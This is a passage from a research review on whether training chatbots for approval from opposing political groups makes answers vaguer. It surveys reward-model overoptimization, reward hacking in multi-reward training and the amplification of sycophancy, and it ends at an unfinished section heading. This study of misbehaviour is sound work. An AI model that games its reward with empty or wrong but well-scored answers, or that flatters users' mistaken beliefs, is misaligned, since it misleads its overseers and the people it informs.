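Stray and colleagues then face the problem that a stronger argument for one side may seem less fair to the other. Deliberately weakening the argument would be unfair too, so an answer should give the strongest case for each side. But "strongest" can't just mean most persuasive, because that would allow manipulation, and there is no widely accepted test for fair persuasion. They propose letting the two sides check each other. They expect people to disapprove of weak or incomplete arguments for their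 own side and of misleading arguments for the other. An answer could then win approval from both sides only if its arguments were strong and honest.

But an empty answer misleads nobody, so objections to misleading arguments can't prevent it. Of the reactions expected from people, only punishing an incomplete case for their own side could prevent it.

In the toy model, this amounts to a penalty for leaving out a side's argument. Suppose each side takes 0.06 off an answer that omits its best contested claim. The answer with two shared claims then falls from 0.60 to 0.54, below the four-claim answer's 0.55, even though a contested claim still lowers the other side's score by 0.10. Any penalty above 0.05 puts the four-claim answer ahead. Stray and colleagues' expectation and the "bland optimum" are compatible with the same scoring rule. They rest on different assumptions about whether people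 are bothered more by a missing argument from their own side or by the presence of one from the other.

The hostile media effect suggests that the other side's arguments bother people a good deal, so part of Stray and colleagues' reasoning counts against their conclusion. They leave the push toward factuality for future work to test. Their survey covers only disputes about values, so it was not designed to test which factual claims remain in an answer. But they argue that facts and values are hard to separate in practice, partly because learning about a policy's consequences can change what people want. If they are right, an answer that left out the disputed facts would also be a poor guide to the values at stake.

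### Approval effect and reward-model error

Agreement-based training could remove contested claims for two reasons. People on both sides may approve more of low-content answers (an approval effect), or the model that predicts their approval may score those answers too highly even though people don't prefer them (reward-model error).

In the toy model, suppose that a language model starts out writing the answer with four claims, and that the penalty for a contested claim is really 0.10. If the reward model predicts that penalty correctly, training moves the language model to the answer with two shared claims, and both predicted and actual approval rise from 0.55 to 0.60. The developers would see nothing wrong in the ratings and would notice the missing claims only if they counted claims.

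Now suppose the real penalty is 0.03 but the reward model predicts 0.10. Training produces the same two-claim answer, and predicted approval again rises from 0.55 to 0.60, but actual approval falls from 0.62 to 0.60. This is a small example of overoptimization, and new human ratings would reveal it.

Researchers could test for an approval effect without training a model, by writing pairs of answers that differ only in how specific they are and asking people on both sides to rate them. The nearest existing evidence comes from elections. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, had a nationally representative sample of US adults choose between candidates who stated their policies more or less precisely. On average, vague positions did not put voters off, and sometimes attracted them. Voters tended to assume that a vague candidate from their own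 party agreed with them, but did not assume the worst about vague candidates from the other party.

A reader could similarly find their own opinion in a vague answer. But vagueness can look evasive, and it doesn't always help politicians. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas ran a survey experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care in the 2020 presidential race. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination, and it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents. It also made her less popular relative to Donald Trump. Both experiments are only indirect evidence about chatbots, since a voter may want a flexible candidate, while a user who asks a question usually wants an answer.

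To find errors in the reward model, developers need both its predicted ratings and people's actual ratings of the same answers. If the predictions are too high for answers with few relevant claims but not for answers with many, the model has the suspected bias. *Can AI Debias the News?* gives reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that language models consistently overestimated how well their own rewrites would work on people, and that their predictions seemed to rest on different psychological assumptions from those that explain real readers' reactions. A reward model trained on human ratings may do better than a language model judging its own work, but developers would have to check this separately for each side, because under the minimum rule an error about just one group can change which answer wins.

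The two causes also need different remedies. More ratings and a better reward model would reduce reward-model error. If there is an approval effect, though, these improvements would strengthen it, because a more accurate reward model would select low-content answers more reliably. Developers would instead have to change the reward itself, for example by asking raters what they learned or by adding points for accurate claims relevant to the question.

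## What research on reward-model overoptimization shows

The reward model in the toy example misjudged only how much approval an answer loses by making a contested claim. Real reward models make many errors, and researchers have measured how the gold score changes as optimization exploits them.

### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people. The OpenAI team instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one this "gold" model scored higher as the better answer. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer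 without human raters, they could track both the proxy and gold scores throughout optimization.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL distance, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to the data and are unrelated to the α in the welfare formula or the β in the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it.

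If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, where the KL distance is 4 nats. The usual formula for the KL distance of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching 4 nats takes about 150 drafts per question. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million drafts. Whatever the values of α and β, the gain disappears at four times the peak's KL distance with best-of-n sampling and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning.

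Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Using larger proxy reward models and training them on more comparisons both reduced overoptimization, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

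Reinforcement learning took a much larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the previous step produced, and the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With best-of-n sampling, it grows only with the logarithm of n. The same KL distance therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. The methods looked more alike in plots of the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

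With a KL penalty, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given KL distance, but not a higher gold score. The penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty would limit how much content a biased reward removes, but only by limiting everything else that training does too.

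Results for individual questions are less regular than the average curves. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The draft with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model has faults of its own, which the experiment cannot detect because it treats that model's scores as the truth.

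### DPO and answer length

DPO can overoptimize too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with ones written by people. As the models moved further from the original model, their win rate rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, though a quadratic in d did about as well.

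Rafailov and colleagues also checked how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward, the score that DPO learns without a reward model. Length predicted it better in smaller models and in models that had stayed closer to the original. They hypothesize that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or is kept close to the original. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

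A hedge such as "some argue" is also a simple feature. If the hypothesis is right and hedges correlate with approval, hedges could become more common even under weak optimization, and a tight KL penalty would do little to prevent this.

The team's explanation for overoptimization in DPO involves conflicting preferences, which opposing groups would supply in large numbers. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B, and another prefers B to A. DPO then does best by leaving the odds between A and B unchanged. But nobody has rated answer C, so a model that moves nearly all its probability to C fits the data as well as one that splits it between A and B. In a small simulation, DPO and related methods did move substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. Ratings that cancel out therefore leave the model's behavior partly undetermined, but the argument doesn't show that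 C would be vague.

### How much optimization the ratings can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide one. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the gain in gold score can be no larger than

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the KL distance, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. While K is the smaller term, the maximum gain grows with √K, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K is the larger term, the comparison data limit the gain. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of that many answers exceeds the average by only a limited amount. Optimizing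 further cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization.

To test the formula, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and generated 8,192 drafts for each of 128 test questions. With the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy could not distinguish between √(ln M) and ln M. With the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better when the labels had no noise.

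Developers should therefore let the KL distance grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, rather than look for one safe distance. Gains from new data also come very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%.

For an agreement-based reward, the formula suggests counting each side's comparisons separately. If one side supplied 300,000 and the other 600, ln M would be 12.6 for the first and 6.4 for the second. A KL distance of 10 nats might then be reasonable for predicting the first side's approval but too large for predicting the second's. However, Aouad and colleagues did not study groups or use human raters in their experiments, and they chose or reweighted existing drafts rather than training a language model with reinforcement learning.

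### How selection amplifies a small bias

The curves above describe scores. A short calculation shows what best-of-n sampling does to a feature of the text, such as its number of relevant claims. Let s be a draft's score and g the feature, each measured in standard deviations from its average over the model's drafts. If s and g are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ, then

g = ρs + noise

where the noise averages zero and is independent of s. Best-of-n sampling keeps the draft with the highest s. The noise plays no part in that choice, so it still averages zero in the winning draft. The average shift in g is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

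| Drafts (n) | Expected maximum score (standard deviations) | Upper bound on KL distance (nats) | Shift in the feature if ρ = 0.2 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 0.65 |

Choosing the highest-scoring draft can reduce the number of claims even when that number correlates only weakly with the score. Suppose that drafts have four relevant claims on average, with a standard deviation of two, and that the number of claims has a correlation of −0.2 with the score, which accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores. Choosing the best of 16 drafts would reduce the average to 3.3 claims, and choosing the best of 1,000 would reduce it to 2.7. Going from 1 draft to 16 would therefore remove more claims than going from 16 to 1,000.

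Reinforcement learning can go further. Under the same assumptions, the ideal result of training with a KL penalty shifts the feature by ρ√(2 × KL distance) standard deviations. With a correlation of −0.2, the number of claims falls by 0.89 standard deviations at 10 nats, to 2.2, and by two standard deviations at 50 nats, to zero. Real training uses KL distance less efficiently, so it would remove fewer claims per nat.

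The normal assumption becomes unreliable at about this point, because at higher KL distances the formula would predict a negative number of claims, which is impossible. Scores are also not exactly normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four questions, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. Gao and colleagues give another reason to doubt the assumption. If the proxy score were just a normal gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. They observed a fall instead, which means that the relationship between the scores changes among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones strong optimization selects.

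Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula that does not need the normal assumption:

shift in g = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

U is the share of the model's drafts that score no higher than the given one, and Cov is the covariance. As n grows, U^(n−1) falls almost to zero for every draft except those near the top. The outcome then depends on whether the highest-scoring drafts have the feature, and the overall correlation may be a poor guide to that.

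For example, suppose that detailed answers make up 70% of the drafts that score below the median and 30% of those above it, except that the top 1% are all detailed. About 51% of all drafts are then detailed. Choosing the best of 3 drafts lowers the chance of a detailed answer to 37%, and choosing the best of 16 gives 40%, but choosing the best of 1,000 gives nearly 100%. A developer who tested only small numbers of drafts would conclude that selection removes detail, although strong selection adds it. If the pattern were reversed, with vague answers at the very top, the developer would wrongly conclude that selection adds detail.

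Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's bias toward sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief, predicts how optimization changes answers. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. This is good evidence that optimization shifts answers in the direction of a reward model's bias, but it does not show whether reward models favor or penalize vague answers.

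The same mathematics limits how fast a rare feature can spread. If a share p of the original model's answers has the feature, the change in that share is proportional to p(1 − p) and to the difference in how the reward weights answers with and without it. A given difference therefore has little effect at first when nearly all of the model's answers are detailed or nearly all are vague.

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction. Let m₁ be the average of e^(reward/β) over answers with an unwanted feature, where β is again the strength of the KL penalty, and let m₀ be the same average over answers without it. If m₁ is larger, the developer subtracts β ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that has the feature. They prove that this stops the feature from becoming more common while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it in an experiment. The developer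 also needs a reliable detector for the feature, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

### The minimum over models and the minimum over groups

Taking the minimum of several scores is also a known defense against overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and scored each answer by the lowest of the five predictions. If one model overrates an answer, its score doesn't rise unless the other four overrate it too.

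The team made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling, using the average score from the five reward models still led to overoptimization, but using the lowest score did not, even with 12,500 drafts. With reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the gold score was lower.

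Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. They found that taking the lowest score in the ensemble was generally worse than other ways of combining the models, though the differences were small. Ensembles also failed whenever all their members made the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for averaged scores. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, but training still converges on whatever bias the models share.

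An agreement-based reward may use the same formula but take the minimum over groups instead. The models in an ensemble all predict the same thing, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, whereas models for two groups predict different things and can both be right. In Xiong and Singh's version of the problem, everyone agrees on how an answer scores on each quality, such as safety or helpfulness, and the groups differ only in how much weight they think each quality deserves, so more data would not remove the disagreement.

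The minimum over groups therefore lacks the protection that an ensemble gives. Suppose an answer's real approval is 70% in one group and 50% in the other, but the second group's reward model predicts 65%. The predicted minimum is then 65%, and the first group's model cannot correct it because it predicts different people's approval. Another model of the second group might have predicted 50% and exposed the error. A developer who wanted both kinds of protection would need an ensemble for each group.

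Even that would not remove errors that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built from the same pretrained model tend to overrate the same answers. Developers would probably build every group's reward model from one pretrained model, since pretraining another is expensive. These models might then overrate the same low-content answer, and developers would mistake the shared error for agreement between the groups.

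Each reward model's scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant, which makes the minimum across models meaningless. To fix this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to about zero. If each group had its own reward model, a score would then mean roughly "better or worse than the answers this group usually compares". This would put the groups on a common scale, but the scores would not show whether a group disliked all the answers.

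### When one reward is easier to raise than another

Combining several rewards can make a model worse at its task even if each reward is accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with the sum of three rewards, one each for a correct answer, the right format and staying within a length limit. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were wrong.

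When rewards are added together, a point for format counts as much as a point for accuracy, and format is much easier to learn. The training method compared eight answers to the same problem and reinforced the better ones. Once most of the eight were short and wrong, there was often no correct answer to reinforce, so the model had trouble recovering. By the end of training, its average accuracy on three tests had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5%. But another model trained with the same fixed weights improved from 8.5% to 15.9%.

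Yuan and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the weights during training. Their method gives more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving, and it raised the first model's accuracy to 60.7%. A simpler method, which only gives more weight to lower rewards, reached 43.5%. The team did not test optimizing the lowest reward alone, and the simpler method is the closest they came to it.

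If one political group is easier to please than the other, training on a fixed average of their approval could favor the easier group. Training on the lower of the two scores avoids this, because raising the higher score gains nothing. But the same problem could return if a developer adds points for accurate, relevant claims to keep answers informative. If approval is easier to raise than the number of such claims, the total score could rise while answers lose information. Yuan and colleagues leave strongly conflicting rewards to future work, so we don't know how likely this is.

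### Scores and content

Nearly all the evidence in these studies comes from scores. Gao et al., Aouad et al. and Coste et al. report scores from a gold reward model, and Rafailov et al. report how often GPT-4 prefers one summary to another. A few results describe the text itself, such as its length or whether it agrees with a user's mistake. The closest evidence of lost content is from Eisenstein et al., whose summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers when the model was rewarded for factual consistency. But none of these experiments counted relevant claims or used ratings from opposing political groups.

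More experiments of this kind would not detect an effect of optimizing for approval itself, because a falling gold score can only show reward-model error.

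## Do people on opposing sides approve of vaguer answers?

No published study appears to have had people on opposing sides rate chatbot answers that differ only in how specific they are. Several related studies show how people react to hedging, vagueness or balance, but most change more than one of these at a time.

### One-sided and balanced answers

The largest set of ratings comes from Stray and colleagues' survey testing maximum equal approval. An answer meets this standard if both sides approve of it equally and as much as possible. The researchers chose 20 US policy disputes, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For nearly every dispute, they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to highly charged. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick.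 GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short opening, a paragraph for each side, and a closing about the trade-offs. All the answers were about 150 words or shorter.

Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response." Scores run from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with 0.5 as neutral, so a score of 0.68 is an average rating, not the share of people who approved.

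| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%.

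These scores give rough estimates of the two quantities in the toy model, the rise in approval among a side's supporters when an answer includes their case and the fall among opponents. Conservatives gave the conservative-only answer 0.74 and the balanced answer 0.68, so adding the liberal case lowered their rating by 0.06. They gave the liberal-only answer 0.47, so adding the conservative case raised their rating by 0.21. The liberals' ratings produce the same two figures. The rise is three and a half times the fall, which in the toy model would keep contested material in an answer. If the two effects simply add up, an answer that left out both cases would score only about 0.53.

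That last figure is an extrapolation, because nobody in the survey rated such an answer. The types of answer also differed in tone, because the prompt for the one-sided answers asked for arguments to be stated declaratively, as facts. Some readers may therefore have disliked the opposing answer's tone as well as its argument. An answer can also argue for a side with several numbers or none. The ratings are therefore good evidence that people want to see their own side's argument, but they don't show whether people want it in specific terms.

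Some issues differed greatly from the averages. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the question did not have two sides. A loss of 26% is about as large as the average gain from seeing one's own case, so on the most divisive issues, leaving out both cases might win at least as much approval as including both.

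The wording of the rating question also affects the ratings. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, instead of whether they approved of it, the balanced answer scored at most 2% lower on average than the answer that took their side. A developer who asked raters about fairness would therefore penalize answers less for including the other side's arguments than one who asked about approval.

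### Complaints about generic answers

Stray and colleagues did not measure hedging or claim density, but they asked participants to explain what they liked or disliked. They then had a language model sort the comments that came with very high ratings (0.75 or above) or very low ones (0.25 or below). Very low ratings made up 4% of the ratings for balanced answers, 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided answers.

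The table gives four of the complaints that relate to low content. The first figure in each cell is the share of very low ratings that came with the complaint. The figure in brackets is the approximate share of all ratings, calculated by multiplying the first figure by the share of ratings that were very low.

| Complaint | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified, lacking nuance | 43% (3.0%) | 39% (5.5%) | 45% (1.8%) |
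| Generic or canned | 15% (1.1%) | 12% (1.7%) | 18% (0.7%) |
| Unclear, including vague or full of buzzwords | 10% (0.7%) | 6% (0.8%) | 20% (0.8%) |
| False balance | 6% (0.4%) | 7% (1.0%) | 10% (0.4%) |

People who strongly disliked a balanced answer were more likely to call it generic, unclear or falsely balanced. But few people strongly disliked balanced answers, so these complaints were no more common overall than they were for other answers.

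This probably understates how many people found the answers empty. A bland answer is more likely to get a middling score than a very low one, and the team did not sort the comments that came with middling scores, which made up 54% of the ratings of balanced answers.

Among people who rated a balanced answer very highly, 66% praised its balance, 3% its evidence and 1% its concrete examples. For default answers, the figures were 29%, 10% and 4%. Only 9% of those who liked a balanced answer said that it took a reasoned stance, compared with 20% for default answers. Either people cared little about evidence, or the balanced answers, with one short paragraph per side, contained little of it. Stray and colleagues released all the answers and ratings, so other researchers could count the claims in each answer to find out which explanation is right.

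People seem to mind getting no answer at all. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of refusals in general, found that explaining an occasional refusal raised users' satisfaction with that refusal from 1.23 to 1.91, but their average satisfaction across all responses stayed slightly below that of users who saw no refusals.

### Ambiguity as disagreement over cases

The most direct evidence on vagueness uses proposals and rules instead of chatbot answers. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, call a text ambiguous if people disagree about what it means in practice. Their measure, DELTA, needs a set of texts, a set of concrete cases and a varied group of raters. For each text and case, a rater answers two yes-or-no questions: does the text permit this, and does it prohibit this? With yes as 1 and no as 0, the rater's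 judgment is

x = [permits + (1 − prohibits)] / 2

A rater who finds that the text permits the case scores 1, and one who finds that it prohibits the case scores 0. One who answers no to both questions, because the text doesn't settle the matter, scores 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all raters, then

DELTA = the average over all cases of 4x̄(1 − x̄)

The score is 0 if raters agree on every case and 1 if every case splits them evenly.

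Suppose a university expects everyone to treat one another with respect, and four people apply this rule to two cases. In the first, a college invites a controversial novelist to speak. All four say the rule permits it, so x̄ is 1 and the case scores 0. In the second, a professor hangs a pro-police flag on an office door. Two people say the rule permits it, one says the rule prohibits it, and one says it does neither, so x̄ is 0.625 and the case scores 0.94. The rule's DELTA score is the average of the two case scores, 0.47.

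The measure detects when readers apply the same words differently, which is one part of vagueness. It can miss the other part, which is that a vague statement rules little out. A platitude gets the maximum score of 1 if every rater finds that it doesn't settle any case. But if they all take it to permit everything, it scores 0, the same as a perfectly clear rule. Hedges affect the score only if they change how people apply the text.

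Collecting enough human judgments would be expensive, so Dong and colleagues had language models invent the cases and simulate the raters. To check this method, they wrote 20 campus speech policies, ranging from strict legal tests to platitudes, and had people apply them to 20 real controversies. Thirty people, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, rated each policy. The simulated and human rankings of the policies agreed only moderately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order. The test covered only 20 policies in one field, but the method did much better than asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was.

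In a second test, the team wrote some policies that sounded vague but that simulated raters would apply in the same way, and others that sounded precise but rested on a disputed term. Language models that judged ambiguity from the text alone ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the DELTA order. The test shows that people can understand precise-sounding wording in conflicting ways. It doesn't show how often such models misjudge ordinary text, because the team designed the policies to mislead them.

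### Ambiguity and support from both groups

Dong and colleagues expected ambiguity to help people agree, because it postpones arguments about details. They tested this on four public consultations on Pol.is, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. One was about regulating Uber in Taiwan, and three were about climate policy in Austria. Pol.is sorts participants into two groups by how they vote. The team measured each statement's support by the lower of the two groups' agreement rates, which is the minimum rule.

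More ambiguous statements did not win more support. The main test covered 413 statements on which at least a fifth of each group had voted, and it found no significant link between ambiguity and support in any of the four consultations. When the team varied how many people had to vote on a statement for it to count, no consultation had a stable positive correlation at any cutoff. In the energy consultation, more ambiguous statements tended to win less support at every cutoff, and at some cutoffs the correlation was clearly different from zero.

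These data are evidence against a strong and general benefit from ambiguity, but not against a weak one. With 63 statements, as in the Uber consultation, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.25 in either direction. Errors in the simulated ratings also make real correlations look smaller. If these ratings match human ones no better than they did for campus speech, and their errors are unrelated to support, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.14. No single consultation could reliably distinguish that from zero, but a similar effect in all four would probably have been visible.

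The second dataset comes from an experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for small groups to agree on. Dong and colleagues analyzed 1,706 agreement ratings of the top-ranked statements from 203 discussions in which members had started out on both sides. As ambiguity increased, the share of "strongly agree" ratings fell significantly. "Slightly agree" and neutral ratings together rose by about as much, and the share of people who disagreed changed only modestly.

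Vaguer wording weakened supporters' agreement without reducing disagreement, which suggests that it did not make the statements easier for opponents to accept. A reward for average agreement would therefore favor clearer statements, while a reward based on the least satisfied person might hardly change with clarity. A reward that counts only whether people agree would not capture the drop from "strongly" to "slightly". This matters most to developers who collect only yes-or-no approval.

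This evidence is all observational. People who write clear proposals may also write better ones, and the Habermas data include only winning statements, so an ambiguous statement needed other merits to be included. The analysis also doesn't control for length. If people prefer longer statements because they seem more thoughtful, and longer statements are also less ambiguous, the comparison could hide a benefit from ambiguity. The team machine-translated every Pol.is statement into English before scoring it. The simulated raters included a Michigan homeowner for a British debate about prisons, and the team did not check the simulated ratings against human ones in either dataset.

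Voting on a proposal also differs from rating an answer. Dong and colleagues suggest that vague proposals fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice. A chatbot's answer won't become law, so readers have less reason to worry about what it leaves open. In contrast, *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalog of slanted writing techniques, summarizes evidence that readers process vague statements quickly and fill the gaps with the meaning they prefer. Tomz and Van Houweling's voters did much the same with vague candidates from their own party. Readers may therefore approve of vagueness more in a text they skim than in a proposal they expect to live under.

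### Prompts that ask for neutrality

A study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall offers better evidence that people like noncommittal language. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), the researchers put 30 political questions to 24 language models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers. Both Republicans and Democrats thought that most of the models leaned left. When the researchers then told models to be neutral, people found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to use the models.

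The neutral answers used more words such as "balance," "careful" and "complex," which are typical of vague writing. But the prompt changed several things at once, and any of them could explain the higher ratings. Harrison contrasts two answers about the death penalty. One, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. The neutral one, from a Google model, expressed uncertainty, gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that US states were divided. It was more hedged and more balanced than the first, and it may also have contained more information.

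According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the neutral prompt reduced perceived left-leaning bias especially among Republicans. Since most default answers seemed to lean left, it would have moved them closer to Republicans' views even if neither side cared about hedging.

Hall told Harrison that people might see bias in an answer that simply states the facts. If so, raters would mark down plain factual claims even when they were true, and a model could gain approval by softening them. This would support the approval effect more directly. Hall and his coauthors planned to test this possibility on questions with clear factual answers.

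Neutral wording also seems to help human speakers. Walker, who studied how listeners judge speakers describing political events, told the news site PsyPost that politically biased language won the most trust from a speaker's own side, while neutral language won the most across both sides. The GPT answers in Stray and colleagues' survey show the same pattern. But a speaker can replace a loaded term with a neutral one without dropping any facts.

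### Softer wording with the same verdict

Psychologists have studied conversational receptiveness, which means using language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Its main techniques are hedging claims, pointing out areas of agreement, acknowledging the other person's perspective and putting things in positive terms. Someone can be highly receptive and still tell the other person that they are wrong.

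In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) treat hedging as a merit because it helps a text seem receptive. They had a language model score 2,860 texts from earlier research on ten features, each from 0 to 4, and estimated how much each feature contributed to human ratings of receptiveness. Each point of hedging raised the predicted rating by 0.107, and each point of acknowledging the other person's view raised it by 0.130. A point of hostility or contempt lowered it by 0.351, more than three times the effect of a point of hedging.

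The team then tested whether people prefer receptive answers. They took Reddit posts in which someone asks whether they were in the wrong, along with replies that said yes. A language model rewrote each reply to be more receptive without changing its verdict, and 200 people compared the versions. On a seven-point quality scale, the rewrites of human replies scored 1.50 points higher than the originals, while the rewrites of AI replies scored only 0.13 points higher.

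This preference did not depend on sympathy for the person asking. Participants who also thought the asker was in the wrong rated the rewritten human replies 1.66 points higher. The rewrites were almost exactly as long as the originals, so length does not explain the gain. Isley and colleagues did not count claims, but the rewrites show that an answer can become more likable while keeping a conclusion its reader won't enjoy.

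The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from hedging, because the rewrites combined several techniques and also removed harsh language. The gap between 1.50 and 0.13 suggests that blunt human comments had much more room for improvement. AI-written replies were already more receptive on average, and rewriting helped less when the original was more receptive, so softening a chatbot's answers further might add little approval. Personal advice also differs from political information, because a hedge can spare people's feelings about their own behavior in a way it can't on a question about tax rates.

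Pushing for softer wording can also change the substance. Isley and colleagues measured whether models judged a person less harshly when that person told the story than when a neutral narrator did. A score of 0.5 means the narrator made no difference, and a higher score means the model favored the user. Telling models to be more receptive raised the score from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models first wrote an answer and then revised only its wording, they became much more receptive, but their scores stayed close to where they started, at 0.48 and 0.50. An agreement-based reward is more like the first method, because it scores the whole answer and doesn't hold the conclusion fixed.

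### What people reward

People on both sides of an issue clearly reward balance. Only one of these studies had both sides rate balanced and one-sided answers. Balanced answers did best, and the two sides' scores differed by only 0.01 on average. The evidence that people reward hedging is weaker. They like the courteous or neutral wording that often comes with hedges, but none of these studies changed the hedges alone. The best available data on vagueness show no general gain in support from both groups and some loss of enthusiasm.

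These results are evidence against the strongest version of the approval effect, in which both sides prefer answers that say less. A weaker version could still be true, in which people want to see their side's case but don't much care whether it includes figures and evidence. Human approval would then do little to keep specific claims in an answer. If people would approve of two answers equally but the reward model slightly overrates the vaguer one, training makes the vaguer one more common.

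## Reward models that favor vague text, and models trained to say less

If a reward model scores vague answers too highly, training can make answers vaguer even when nobody prefers them that way. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in how specific they were, and found that reward models agreed with expert readers no more often than chance.

### A test with two rewrites

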